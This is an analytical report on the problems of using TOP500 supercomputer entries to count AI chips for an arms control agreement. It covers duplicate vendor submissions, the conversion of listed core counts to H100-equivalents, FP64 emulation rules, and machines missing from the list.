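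The other oddity is in a field called n-half, which should hold the problem size at which the machine reaches half its top speed. LineShine's value is 29,880,729, which is n divided by the cube root of 2, again to the last digit. A problem of that size needs half as many operations as one of size n. Someone apparently calculated the value with the wrong formula instead of measuring it. The other leading systems have a zero in this field. The mistake is harmless, but it suggests that nobody checks the minor fields.

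### Anonymous systems from vendors

The best-documented problem with the list's accuracy is that manufacturers submitted many near-identical systems on behalf of internet companies. This became obvious around 2017. In November of that year, The Next Platform complained that research machines had been pushed off the list by clusters at telecommunications companies and service providers that mostly ran network software.

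In a June 2018 article on the TOP500's own website, Jones, then a vice-president at the consultancy NAG, found that 124 of the 500 entries were identical copies of others. He wrote that a vendor would run HPL once on one machine and then submit an entry for every copy it had sold. Removing the copies left 376 systems. Lenovo fell from 117 systems to 61 and lost first place among manufacturers to HPE, which fell from 79 to 62.

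Jones also counted 283 anonymous systems, more than half the list. About 238 belonged to cloud, web-hosting and similar companies. The other 45 had labels such as "Energy Company (A)", which he guessed was Eni because the machine was in Italy. Readers can often make that sort of guess about a large industrial computer, but have no hope of doing so for one of a dozen identical clusters at "Service Provider T".

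Gilad Shainer, vice-president of marketing at the network company Mellanox, similarly estimated that 247 of the systems on the June 2018 list did no high-performance computing in their daily work. The Next Platform reported that removing them cut the United States from 124 systems to 85, and China from 206 to 29. Mellanox had an interest in the result, because most of the systems Shainer removed used Ethernet, and most of those he kept used InfiniBand, which Mellanox sold. Even so, his total is close to what one would expect from Jones's count of anonymous hosting companies. The raw 2018 list was therefore a very poor basis for comparing the two countries' scientific computing.

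The practice continued for years. According to ServeTheHome's *Top500 November 2018 Our New Systems Analysis and What Must Stop* (2018), 52 of Lenovo's 69 new systems looked like hosting clusters. In ServeTheHome's *Top500 June 2019 Our New Systems Analysis* (2019), Lenovo had 47 of the 94 new systems, and 31 of the 94 used the same 2016 processor and 40-gigabit Ethernet. By November 2022, ServeTheHome attributed 24 of 41 new entries to the practice. It said Lenovo ran HPL on part of a large installation and submitted the result before the customer put the servers to ordinary work.

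Lenovo's data-centre president, Kirk Skaugen, told insideHPC (2018) that the company had set out to become the world's largest provider of TOP500 systems by 2020 and had done so two years early. WRAL TechWire (2018) asked whether the success came from Lenovo's purchase of IBM's server business. Scott Tease, who ran Lenovo's high-performance computing division, replied that fewer than ten listings had come from IBM and that Lenovo had "organically won and installed" the other hundred or more. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the complaint, which was about what customers used the servers for and whether each one had run the test.

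Jones was milder than most critics. He pointed out that counting every copy is legitimate and even necessary if the list exists to track manufacturers' market shares. The objection applies when people use the list to follow individual sites or the adoption of technologies, which clearly includes using it as a registry of individual machines.

These clusters do less damage to a chip agreement than one would expect from the numbers, because most had no accelerators and deleting them would remove little AI throughput. A registrar can find them by looking for repeated core counts and speeds, Ethernet networks and unnamed customers. A few still appear on the June 2026 list, such as a Lenovo system at "Service Provider B" in China, ranked 411th with 81,920 cores and no power figure (TOP500, 2026). The registrar should ask the manufacturer who the customer is before deleting such an entry, because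 a company with something worth declaring might also want to stay anonymous.

### Runs on part of a machine, and old results

Even a famous computer's entry may cover only part of the machine. When Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, took first place in June 2018, the HPL run used 4,356 nodes. The Next Platform understood that the laboratory had installed 4,608. The other 252 nodes held six NVIDIA accelerators each, so an inspector relying on the entry would find 1,512 more accelerators than expected. The difference was not suspicious, since large new machines nearly always have some nodes out of order.

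The core count can also differ between benchmarks. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists Aurora with 9,264,128 cores for HPL and 8,159,232 for HPL-MxP, and El Capitan with 11,340,000 and 11,039,616. El Capitan's HPL-MxP row also has an older HPL speed, 1.742 exaflops instead of 1.809, so that row's figures probably date from before the machine reached its present size. A registrar who divided one benchmark's speed by the other's core count would get the wrong speed per core.

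Results stay on the list until faster machines displace them, and nobody has to repeat the run. TOP500's *Lenovo HR650x, Xeon Gold 6133 20C 2.5GHz, 25G Ethernet* shows an anonymous system from 2018 falling from 274th place in June 2019 to 498th in June 2021, with an unchanged result of 1.52 petaflops. ZZ6, a system from 2020, was still in 477th place in November 2025. If its owner had scrapped it in 2023, the entry would have stayed unless someone told the compilers, who ask to be told about entries that are no longer valid.

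An entry shows that a machine existed when it ran HPL. Few entries in the November 2026 edition are new, so most of the list is evidence about earlier dates. For a baseline declaration, a registrar would have to ask each site whether the machine is still there and whether it has grown.

### The core and power figures

The number of cores, which looks like the most useful field for counting chips, combines different kinds of units. The submission form has this field as processors, and the data file labels it "number-of-processors", but the values are cores. For machines with graphics processors, TOP500 adds the cores of the general-purpose processors to the accelerators' "streaming multiprocessors", the blocks of arithmetic circuits inside each chip.

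With the right specifications, a registrar can reverse the sum. Summit's nodes each had two 22-core processors and six accelerators with 80 active multiprocessors:

2 × 22 + 6 × 80 = 524

Multiplying by 4,356 nodes gives 2.28 million, the number of cores in its entry. Checking Eagle requires one more assumption, that it uses standard servers with two 48-core processors and eight H100s, each with 132 multiprocessors. That makes 1,152 cores a server, so the listed 2,073,600 cores divide into exactly 1,800 servers, or 14,400 H100s. At 80 gigabytes each, the H100s would have 1.15 petabytes of memory, just enough for Eagle's 1.11-petabyte matrix. The core count and matrix size are unrelated fields, so their agreement is better evidence than either alone. The method fails if the registrar assumes the wrong server design, and a remainder in the division suggests that this has happened.

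Power figures would be a valuable cross-check, because electricity use is hard to hide and utilities keep their own records of it, but submitting them is optional. In the June 2026 data file, the power field is blank for five of the first twenty machines: Eagle, Isambard-AI phase 2, Discovery 6, Maximus-02 and NIPA-CL1. All five use recent NVIDIA AI chips, so the gaps are among the machines most relevant to a chip agreement.

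A missing power figure cannot always be worked out from the Green500, a companion ranking by speed per watt. For Capella, at the technical university in Dresden, dividing speed by efficiency gives 354 kilowatts, but the listed power is 445. The site probably measured efficiency in a separate run at settings that save electricity, so the speed and efficiency figures describe the machine under different conditions.

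When an entry includes a power figure, it is the average over the benchmark run, not the machine's maximum draw. Power use usually falls towards the end of a run, as the unprocessed part of the matrix shrinks and some processors run out of work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that peak power was about 1.5 times the listed figures. At that ratio, LineShine, listed at 42 megawatts, would peak at roughly 63. An inspector who compared the listed figure with the capacity of the site's electrical connection could easily conclude that the extra capacity was for a second, undeclared machine.

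## Estimating AI throughput from a 64-bit ranking

Even an accurate TOP500 entry gives a machine's speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which AI developers hardly use. In June 2026, Fugaku, at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, ranked ninth on the list. CHIE-4, which belongs to the telecommunications company SoftBank, ranked 21st with less than a third of Fugaku's HPL speed, but it is about four times as fast as Fugaku in 16-bit arithmetic. A registrar can work out the 16-bit comparison from the two entries and the chips' specifications.

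### Why FP64 speed and AI throughput have parted

The area of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in significant digits. FP64 has 53 significant binary digits and FP16 has 11, so an FP64 multiplier needs about 20 times the area of an FP16 one. FP64 mainly serves scientists, while most customers want to train and run AI models. Manufacturers have therefore put most of their effort into matrix units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and have enlarged these much more for low precision than for FP64.

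The table gives peak speeds per chip in teraflops (trillions of operations per second). They come from NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 and for its newer eight-chip systems. The Rubin figures are preliminary.

| Chip | FP64 | Dense FP16 | FP16 speed ÷ FP64 speed | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 990 | 15 | 1 |
| B200 | 37 | 2,250 | 61 | 2.3 |
| B300 | 1.3 | 2,250 | about 1,700 | 2.3 |
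| Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 121 | 4.0 |

The B300 is the extreme case. It has the same FP16 speed as the B200, but NVIDIA cut its FP64 speed by more than 95 percent and raised its dense speed in a 4-bit format by 50 percent. AMD is moving in the same direction. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026), by Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues at AMD, gives 78.6 teraflops of FP64 for AMD's MI355X and only 5 for its MI455X.

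Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 131 pieces of scientific and benchmark code on AMD's current chips and found that memory speed limited most of them. This fits a common defence of the trend towards slower FP64 arithmetic, which is that it would hardly affect scientific programs because they spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. But the newer chips have faster memory as well as slower FP64 units. The team projects that FP64 speed would become the limit for about 50 of the 131 on Rubin and roughly 100 on the MI455X.

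This affects the replacement rules in a chip agreement. If the baseline recorded only H100-equivalents, Microsoft could replace Eagle's 14,400 H100s with 6,336 B300s and keep the same AI throughput, but the machine's FP64 peak would fall from 847 petaflops to about 8. That loss might not matter to Microsoft, but it would matter to a weather service, so the baseline should probably record both AI throughput and FP64 peak.

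### From listed cores to H100-equivalents

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, measure a system by taking the advertised dense peak of each AI chip and adding up all the chips. The same can be done with a TOP500 entry in five steps:

1. Identify the accelerator and the general-purpose processor from the system's description, and look up how many of each a server holds.
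2. Add the number of multiprocessors in one accelerator to its share of the server's processor cores.
3. Divide the listed cores by this sum to get the number of accelerators.
4. Multiply by the accelerator's dense FP16 speed.
5. Divide by 990 teraflops.

As a formula:

H100-equivalents = listed cores ÷ (multiprocessors + processor cores per accelerator) × dense FP16 speed ÷ 990

Eagle, whose core count has already given 14,400 H100s, is the easiest case:

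2,073,600 ÷ (132 + 12) × 990 ÷ 990 = 14,400

Its AI throughput is therefore about 14.3 exaflops.

Each MI300A chip in El Capitan has 228 compute units (AMD's name for multiprocessors) and 24 general-purpose cores, for a total of 252. TOP500 lists 11,340,000 cores for the system, which corresponds to exactly 45,000 chips. AMD rates each chip at about 980 teraflops in dense FP16, so the system's total is 44.1 exaflops, or about 44,500 H100-equivalents.

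CHIE-4's servers have two 56-core processors and eight B200s with 148 multiprocessors each:

2 × 56 + 8 × 148 = 1,296

The 662,256 listed cores correspond to exactly 511 servers, which hold 4,088 B200s with a combined throughput of 9.2 exaflops. A cluster would more naturally have 512 servers, so a registrar might ask SoftBank whether it has one more. A single server matters because its eight B200s equal 18 H100s, enough to exceed the 16-chip threshold in the draft treaty.

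Fugaku has no accelerators. Its 7,630,848 cores are in 158,976 Fujitsu A64FX processors, whose vector units handle four FP16 numbers in the space of one FP64 number, so Fugaku's FP16 peak is four times its Rpeak, or 2.15 exaflops. The table also includes JUPITER Booster, in which each GH200 combines 72 processor cores with an H100-class accelerator that has 132 multiprocessors.

| Machine | Rank in June 2026 | Rmax (petaflops) | Chips | AI throughput (exaflops) | H100-equivalents |
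|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 2 | 1,809 | 45,000 MI300A | 44.1 | 44,500 |
| JUPITER Booster | 5 | 1,000 | 23,536 GH200 | 23.3 | 23,500 |
| Eagle | 7 | 561 | 14,400 H100 | 14.3 | 14,400 |
| CHIE-4 | 21 | 135 | 4,088 B200 | 9.2 | 9,300 |
| Fugaku | 9 | 442 | 158,976 A64FX | 2.15 | 2,200 |

CHIE-4's estimated AI throughput is 4.3 times Fugaku's. A registrar can't calculate AI throughput by multiplying every Rmax by the same number, because it is about 5 times Rmax for Fugaku, 25 times for Eagle and 68 times for CHIE-4.

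Dividing a published total by the number of chips can show whether it is plausible. Pilz and colleagues give Summit's FP16 speed as 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Summit had 27,648 NVIDIA V100s, so each would have reached about 1,270 teraflops, more than an H100 from two generations later. The paper also describes the AI cluster Colossus, at 2.0 × 10²⁰, as over 50 times as fast as Summit, which is true only if Summit's figure is 3.5 × 10¹⁸. The exponent in Summit's published figure is almost certainly a misprint, but anyone who copied it into a baseline would overstate the laboratory's throughput tenfold.

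### The entry level in H100s

Dividing Eagle's 561.2 petaflops by its 14,400 H100s gives 39 teraflops of HPL speed per H100. The slowest machine on the November 2026 list reached 2.857 petaflops, according to ServerNews, which is about the speed of 73 H100s. That many H100s would fit in ten standard servers and cost somewhat over $2 million at mid-2025 prices.

Smaller machines get more out of each chip, probably because they lose less time to communication between servers. The same division of cores works for three other H100 systems on the June list:

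| Machine | H100s | HPL speed (petaflops) | HPL speed per H100 (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle, Microsoft | 14,400 | 561.2 | 39.0 |
| Capella, TU Dresden | 576 | 24.06 | 41.8 |
| Otus, University of Paderborn | 108 | 4.66 | 43.1 |
| SSC-24 Energy Module, Samsung | 80 | 3.82 | 47.8 |

At the speed of Samsung's chips, 60 H100s would be enough to enter the list. KAIROS, a machine of about this size in Toulouse, has 64 GH200s and reached 3.05 petaflops. It ranked 446th in June, and its speed is still above the November cut-off. So 73 is a little high for a small, well-tuned cluster, and 60 to 73 is a better range.

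This entry level applies only to H100s and similar chips. At CHIE-4's 33 teraflops per chip, a cluster would need 86 B200s to qualify, equal to about 196 H100s in AI throughput. With B300s it would need at least 2,200 chips, equal to about 5,000 H100s. Even if every eligible machine were on the list, the most AI throughput an unlisted site could have would depend heavily on which chips it had bought.

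### Chips with little or no FP64

Suppose a company has a cluster of 100,000 B300s. Its AI throughput would be 225 exaflops, about five times El Capitan's. Its FP64 peak would be

100,000 × 1.3 teraflops = 0.13 exaflops

CHIE-4 scored slightly more than this on HPL with 4,088 chips, so in June 2026 the cluster could have ranked 22nd at best, despite having 24 times CHIE-4's AI throughput. If SoftBank had built CHIE-4 from 4,088 B300s instead of B200s, its AI throughput would be the same, but its FP64 peak would be 5.3 petaflops and it would rank near 300th.

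The run would also be slow. Each B300 has about 260 gigabytes of memory, so a matrix that filled 80 percent of the cluster's memory would have 51 million rows. Solving it would take eight days at peak speed, compared with about half an hour for Eagle's run. The company could use a matrix with a third as many rows and finish in about seven hours, but few companies would stop a cluster worth billions of dollars for even that long to rank behind CHIE-4.

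Google's TPUs have no FP64 hardware. Their matrix units multiply numbers of 16 bits or fewer and add the products in 32 bits. Software can imitate a 64-bit number with a pair of 32-bit ones, but the pair has only about 48 significant binary digits instead of 53, and the TOP500 rules exclude arithmetic below full 64-bit precision. Google could get a valid HPL result by using the general-purpose processors that feed data to the TPUs. But the result would measure only those processors, so a registrar who estimated AI throughput from it would miss nearly all of the cluster's capacity.

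### What the ban on emulated FP64 does to future entries

Chips with weak FP64 units can still produce FP64-quality results by combining many low-precision calculations. The leading technique is the Ozaki scheme, named after Katsuhisa Ozaki, one of its inventors. The current version works with remainders. To multiply 13 by 17, for example, it would first divide both numbers by 5, 7 and 11 and keep only the remainders:

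| Divisor | 13 leaves | 17 leaves | Product of the remainders | Product leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 4 |
| 11 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 1 |

The only whole number below 385 (5 × 7 × 11) that leaves remainders of 1, 4 and 1 when divided by 5, 7 and 11 is 221, the right answer. The real scheme scales the FP64 matrices to large integers and uses 12 to 16 divisors. The matrix units multiply the small remainders exactly, and the chip then reconstructs the large product from the results.

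NVIDIA is building its product line around this idea. Its cuBLAS mathematics library already offers emulated FP64 as an option, according to *Emulating DGEMM and ZGEMM with INT8 Matrix Engines on Intel Arc GPUs* (2026). For Rubin, NVIDIA lists 200 teraflops of emulated FP64 matrix multiplication beside the 33 teraflops of native FP64. Matsuoka (2026), in *Ozaki 2.5*, explains where such a figure could come from. With 12 divisors, each FP64 multiplication takes 37 passes through the FP8 units, so Rubin's 17,500 teraflops of FP8 could give at most

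17,500 ÷ 37 ≈ 473 teraflops

Converting the numbers into remainders also takes time, and Matsuoka's model projects a speed of 182 to 235 teraflops in a large calculation such as HPL. Nobody has yet checked these projections by measurement.

The TOP500 bans emulating double precision with integers. Rubin would probably use its FP8 units instead, but the rules also require about ⅔n³ operations in double precision, which seems to exclude this too. A cluster of 10,000 Rubins has a native FP64 peak of 0.33 exaflops, which would put it just behind Hangang, 12th on the November list. Matsuoka expects a cluster of this size to reach 1.4 to 1.9 exaflops with emulation, enough for second or third place. Its AI throughput would be 40 exaflops, nearly as much as El Capitan's, so the emulated result would be a much better guide to its importance for AI.

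TOP500 says the ban is meant to keep results comparable across all computers, and Świrydowicz and colleagues give good arguments for keeping it. They estimate that emulation suits less than 10 percent of high-performance computing, because it speeds up only large, dense matrix multiplications. Emulation also needs much more memory. Multiplying two 40,960-by-40,960 matrices takes about 37.5 gigabytes with native FP64 and 100 to 120 gigabytes with emulation.

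Their accuracy test is more worrying for scientists. They multiplied the columns of one matrix by various powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which should leave the product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the same answer every time, but the emulated product lost accuracy as the range of powers grew and was clearly wrong once they ran from about 2⁻³⁴ to 2³⁴. The values in HPL's random matrix vary much less in magnitude, so an emulated run could score well on HPL despite this weakness. AMD has a commercial interest in criticising its rival's approach, but the criticism also applies to its own MI455X.

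The ban therefore suits a ranking of scientific computers but makes the list less useful for estimating AI throughput. As sites replace H100s with chips that have weaker FP64 units, their machines will drop down the list or off it while their AI throughput grows. TOP500 could publish emulated results in a separate column, which would help registrars without changing the ranking.

### HPL-MxP as a remedy

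HPL-MxP is the obvious alternative because it does most of its work in low precision, so a cluster of B300s could do well on it. It also corrects the HPL ranking in the right direction. In June 2026, CHIE-4 reached 3.3 exaflops on HPL-MxP, 24.4 times its HPL speed, which put it ahead of Fugaku. LineShine was only 3.6 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL.

But the score is not a reliable measure of AI throughput, because machines reach very different shares of their peak:

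| Machine | HPL-MxP (exaflops) | Gain over HPL | Share of FP16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 16.7 | 9.6 | 39% |
| JUPITER Booster | 7.92 | 7.9 | 34% |
| CHIE-4 | 3.3 | 24.4 | 36% |
| Fugaku | 2.0 | 4.5 | 93% |

(El Capitan's share refers to the 43,808 chips in its HPL-MxP run.) Fast matrix units spend more of their time waiting for memory and the network than Fugaku's slower processors do, so CHIE-4 is only 1.65 times as fast as Fugaku on HPL-MxP, compared with 4.3 times in peak FP16 speed. Real AI training has similar bottlenecks, so HPL-MxP may sometimes be a fairer measure than peak speed of what machines can do, but it is a worse basis for counting chips.

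Incomplete participation is the bigger problem. At JUPITER Booster's share of peak, Eagle would score 4.8 exaflops on HPL-MxP and rank sixth, and Alps, with 10,400 GH200s, would score 3.5 exaflops. Neither is among the ten best results, probably because neither site submitted one. If two of the ten fastest machines on the TOP500 have no HPL-MxP result, the benchmark can hardly serve as a registry of the other 490.

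A registrar can still use a score as a minimum for a machine's peak speed, since the machine can't run the benchmark faster than its peak. This helps when the manufacturer publishes no FP16 speed.

### Whether LineShine is an AI machine

LineShine shows why such a minimum is useful. Its LX2 processors have matrix hardware, although the system's lack of accelerators could suggest that a chip agreement need not cover it. Each of the 304 cores in an LX2 supports Arm's Scalable Matrix Extension (SME), which adds a matrix unit to a general-purpose processor. The unit multiplies every number in one row by every number in another and adds the products to a square block of running totals. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) puts the unit's peak throughput at about four times that of the core's ordinary vector unit.

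LineShine's TOP500 entry is evidence that it relies on these matrix units. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026) attributes the LX2's FP64 peak of 60.3 teraflops to SME, so the vector units alone would reach about 15. LineShine's HPL result works out to 48 teraflops per processor, which it could not have reached without the matrix units.

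This calculation assumes 45,360 processors, calculated from the listed core count. *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a brain simulation on LineShine, gives 22,680 nodes, which matches if each node has two processors. An earlier paper from April, *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), gives 20,480 nodes for the full machine. The centre may have added the other 2,200 before the June list.

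That earlier paper gives the LX2's FP32 speed as 120.6 teraflops, twice its FP64 speed. If FP16 doubles the speed again, each processor would reach 241 teraflops and LineShine as a whole would reach 10.9 exaflops, or about 11,000 H100-equivalents. The HPL-MxP result gives a minimum of 7.92 exaflops, or 8,000 H100-equivalents. This exceeds the machine's FP32 peak of 5.5 exaflops, so the run must have used a format faster than FP32. Even the higher estimate is less than half of JUPITER Booster's AI throughput, although the two machines' HPL-MxP scores are almost identical.

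Pilz and colleagues offer a test for chips not in their reference list of AI hardware. The chip should support a format such as FP16 or INT8 and have dedicated matrix units and fast memory. The LX2 meets all three conditions, and its memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second is higher than an H100's 3.35. They also require that someone has trained a notable AI model on the chip. It is less clear whether the LX2 meets this condition, but the April paper describes using LineShine and the standard AI software PyTorch to train models with billions of parameters to predict the forces between atoms.

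LineShine may nevertheless fail their size test, which requires at least 1 percent of the leading AI supercomputer's performance. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, reports that xAI's Colossus 2 cluster has over 550,000 Blackwell chips. If these have the B200's FP16 speed, 1 percent of the cluster's performance is about 12.4 exaflops, slightly more than the higher estimate for LineShine. The size test suits a study of the AI industry, but under an arms control agreement with a fixed limit, there would be no reason to exempt a machine because others had grown.

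Training AI on LineShine would also be expensive. Cozma gives the LX2's power as 690 watts, about the same as an H100's maximum, but the LX2 has roughly a quarter of the H100's FP16 speed. A country would choose LX2s for training only if it couldn't buy enough H100s. Such a country might accept the electricity bill, and an exemption for general-purpose processors would give it a reason to.

So an agreement should probably count LineShine, but a rule covering every processor with matrix units would be too broad. *SMEPilot* (2026) reports that Apple's M4 and recent phone chips from MediaTek and Qualcomm also support SME. A minimum speed per chip would exclude these, but it would have to be below a quarter of an H100-equivalent to include the LX2. Then 66 LX2s, or 33 of LineShine's nodes, would reach the draft treaty's 16-chip threshold.

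### Error bounds and cases where the method fails

When the server design is known and the cores divide exactly, the estimate is usually within about 5 percent for the hardware used in the run. The table shows how common mistakes affect it.

| Mistake or uncertainty | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Forgetting the general-purpose cores | 9% too high for Eagle, 55% too high for JUPITER Booster |
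| Taking an H100 NVL for the standard H100 SXM | 18% too high |
| Dividing Rpeak by the H100's FP64 peak to count Eagle's chips | 12% too low |
| Using speeds with sparsity | Twice too high |
| Missing nodes that sat out the run | 5% too low for Summit |

Sparsity is the easiest of these to get wrong, because NVIDIA's specifications give FP16 and FP8 speeds with sparsity for the B300 and B200 but without it for Rubin. Świrydowicz and colleagues, for example, use 10,000 teraflops as the B300's FP8 speed, which is close to NVIDIA's figure with sparsity, but for the B200 they use the one without sparsity.

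The choice of format will matter more for new chips than any of these mistakes. Counting in FP16 or FP8 makes little difference when comparing the H100, B200 and MI300A, because each is roughly twice as fast in FP8. Rubin's speed rises more than fourfold, from 4,000 to 17,500 teraflops, so one Rubin equals 4 H100s in FP16 and nearly 9 in FP8. If the parties don't agree on a format, their honest counts of H100 equivalents in the same building could differ by a factor of two.

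The method works badly for the 209 machines without accelerators on the November list. Many of their processors have no matrix units, so their AI throughput is small, but recent Intel server processors do have matrix units. The registrar would have to look up each processor model and might find no published FP16 speed. If the machine has no HPL-MxP score either, its entry gives hardly any basis for an estimate.

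Machines with several kinds of node cause a different problem, because one core count can match several combinations of servers. The site's own description of the machine may show which combination is right. New accelerators are also difficult. China Telecom's CTyun HPC, new on the November list, combines Hygon processors with MetaX C588 accelerators. A registrar can't convert its core count without knowing how many multiprocessors each accelerator has and how TOP500 counted them.

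## Finding scientific machines the list leaves out

A registrar can use the TOP500 to calculate H100-equivalents only for machines on the list. Some research and government machines outside China are missing, for reasons such as the operator's objection to the benchmark or the machine's age, and the best way to find one depends on why it is missing.

### Blue Waters

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois kept Blue Waters, one of the largest computers of its day, off the list on principle. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) approved a $208 million grant for the machine in 2007, and Cray built it after IBM withdrew in 2011. Dunning and Kramer (2012), in *Blue Waters one year later*, called it the largest system Cray had ever fielded. It was ready for the November 2012 edition. According to Kramer (2012), in *Is There a Life After the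 Top500?*, the last components came in early October and a trial period for users began in early November.

Blue Waters would have ranked high on the TOP500. According to NCSA's *Blue Waters history*, four scientific applications had each sustained more than a petaflop on it by January 2013, and another had reached 2.2 petaflops. Computers nearly always run HPL faster than real applications, so Blue Waters would have been comfortably among the 23 systems above one petaflop that insideHPC's *New TOP500 List is Full of Surprises* (2012) counted. It would probably have made the top ten, which included a Texas machine at 2.6 petaflops.

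William Kramer, the project's deputy director, gave the reasons that November in a column, *Top problems with the TOP500* (Kramer, 2012). He argued that HPL tests only one kind of calculation and that the wish for a high rank leads sites to buy unbalanced machines. For the same money, NCSA could have had three to four times the peak speed by using only nodes with graphics processors and cutting memory and storage to a minimum. That machine would almost certainly have topped the list, but many scientists would have struggled to program it. Kramer also objected that a site's rank depended mostly on its budget, and that some systems appeared on the list while their makers were still assembling them. With the NSF's approval, he announced that Blue Waters would never submit a result.

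Strohmaier and colleagues defended HPL in 2015 on the grounds that it tracks long-term trends well enough, but this doesn't address Kramer's complaint about what sites buy. His other objection was that HPL reveals little about other kinds of work. TOP500 now partly meets this objection by also publishing results for HPCG, a benchmark that depends mainly on memory and network speed. TOP500 reports that LineShine leads the HPCG ranking with 22 petaflops. That is 1 percent of its HPL speed, which supports his point.

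Some of his proposed reforms would have been very useful in a registry. He wanted sites to report their machines' memory and the list to include only machines in their final configuration and in full service.

Public information was enough to find Blue Waters. The NSF funded it publicly, more than 1,000 people visited its building at an open house in 2010, and NCSA published the number of racks. A registrar could find similar machines through research funders' grants, university contracts and suppliers' announcements. Some of the sites that boycott the list may have unpublished HPL results, because they run the benchmark when they commission a machine, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*.

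A treaty could close this gap fairly easily by binding the government, which could then require its universities to declare their machines. The declaration would need a chip count but no benchmark, so Kramer's objections would not apply. The harder cases are the "many government and industry sites" that Kramer wrote stay off the list without telling anyone.

### Classified machines

Some of those sites do secret work. Intelligence agencies and parts of the armed forces own large computers that they don't discuss, and the number of these machines isn't public.

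Military work alone doesn't keep a machine off the list. El Capitan belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads, and its entry gives the laboratory, the town, the number of cores and the electrical power. Tuolumne, a smaller machine with the same chips at the same laboratory, ranked 14th in June 2026. Its 1,161,216 cores correspond to exactly 4,608 MI300A chips. The laboratory was just as open about Sequoia, which led the list in June 2012. TOP500's *No. 1 system in June 2012* gives its 96 racks and 98,304 nodes. The CM-5 that led the first list was also at a weapons laboratory.

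These laboratories keep their calculations secret but disclose their hardware. They have some reason to advertise it, since a fast computer helps convince other governments that the United States can maintain its warheads without test explosions. A codebreaking agency probably has reason to hide its computer, because the computer's size could help an adversary judge which codes are still safe.

The entries also do little to separate military from civilian machines. In the June 2026 data file, Meuer and colleagues list the field of both the military machine El Capitan and the civilian machine Frontier as "Research".

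A classified computer still needs a building, cooling and a large electricity supply. Official budgets and audit reports are worth searching because they may list a construction project or a new substation even when they omit the computer. Chip suppliers' sales records would be better evidence. If a supplier has delivered 20,000 AI chips to a government and the declared sites hold 15,000, the government has to account for the other 5,000. It could let inspectors count the chips without revealing what they calculate, much as inspectors under START I counted missiles without learning their targets.

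### Why an inventory can't have 500 places

A machine can also leave the list because other people bought faster ones. The speed of the 500th system has more than doubled since 2020:

| Edition | Speed of the 500th system (petaflops) |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1.23 |
| November 2020 | 1.32 |
| June 2024 | 2.13 |
| November 2025 | 2.57 |
| June 2026 | 2.66 |
| November 2026 | 2.86 |

The 2020 figures come from TOP500 (2020), and the 2024 and 2025 figures come from Balci (2026), *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*. An unchanged machine with 2.6 petaflops qualified for the list in November 2025 but not in June 2026. According to TOP500, the last system on the June list had ranked 476th six months earlier, so all 24 systems below it had dropped off the list.

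These departures can distort national totals. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) lists 30 Chinese systems in June, and Xinhua reports 18 in November. The missing 12 may all still be running, because a batch of similar old clusters can fall below the cut-off together.

The number of new systems determines how fast the list loses old ones. If the number were constant, a machine would stay for an average of

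500 ÷ new systems per edition

At the rate of about 190 per edition that held until 2012, this comes to 2.6 editions, or 16 months. At November's rate of 27, it comes to 18.5 editions, or more than nine years, so the problem is much milder now than it was.

It is mild only because companies rarely submit their AI clusters. At the end of 2025, five American cloud companies controlled about 71 percent of the world's AI computing, 翁 reports. Suppose they submitted 412 clusters, each slightly faster than Capella, the Dresden machine that ranked 88th in June with 576 H100s. The new entries would take every place from 88th to 499th and push Capella down to 500th. Everything that had ranked below Capella, including most of the scientific machines, would drop off the list. The companies would need roughly

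412 × 576 = 237,312 H100s

or 1.6 percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates are in use. (Chips with weaker FP64 units would score lower, so the companies would need more of those.) Complete reporting by companies would therefore make the TOP500 a worse inventory of science.

An inventory needs a threshold in fixed units, such as 16 H100-equivalents. Whether a site has to declare a machine then depends only on that site's hardware, and the machine stays in the inventory until its owner reports that it has gone. If inspectors find an undeclared machine above the threshold, its government has broken a rule, whereas a machine missing from a ranking may simply be too slow to qualify. Meuer and Strohmaier could avoid defining a supercomputer by fixing the length of their list, but the parties to a treaty would have to agree on a definition, however arbitrary.

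A registrar can recover some of the missing machines by merging old editions of the list. Every system listed since November 2020 reached at least 1.32 petaflops, so the merged file would include many machines that have dropped off since then. It would still miss small new ones. A 2-petaflop machine that started up in 2025 was too slow for any edition published after it was built, even though it matches the HPL speed of some 40 to 50 H100s, about three times the draft treaty's threshold.

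### Partitions

One site may have several entries. The University of Bristol's Isambard-AI has two rows on the June 2026 list, with phase 1 ranked 238th and phase 2 ranked 13th. Each GH200 chip adds 204 cores to a row's total, so the two rows correspond to 168 and 5,040 chips. Before adding them up, a registrar would have to check whether the phase 2 run used any phase 1 nodes, because the sum would count any shared chips twice.

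Sometimes an entry's name shows that it leaves out some of the site's hardware, as with Paderborn's "Otus (GPU only)" and the German climate computing centre's "Levante GPU extension". For a chip agreement, the accelerated part is usually the one that matters, but the LX2 shows why a registrar should also look up the processors in the rest.

In the June data file, Meuer and colleagues give each site a number as well as each system. El Capitan and Tuolumne share one site number, and so do Eni's HPC6 and HPC7. A registrar could use these numbers to group rows, but they identify the customer more reliably than the building. For example, a cloud company with halls in three cities might have only one site number.

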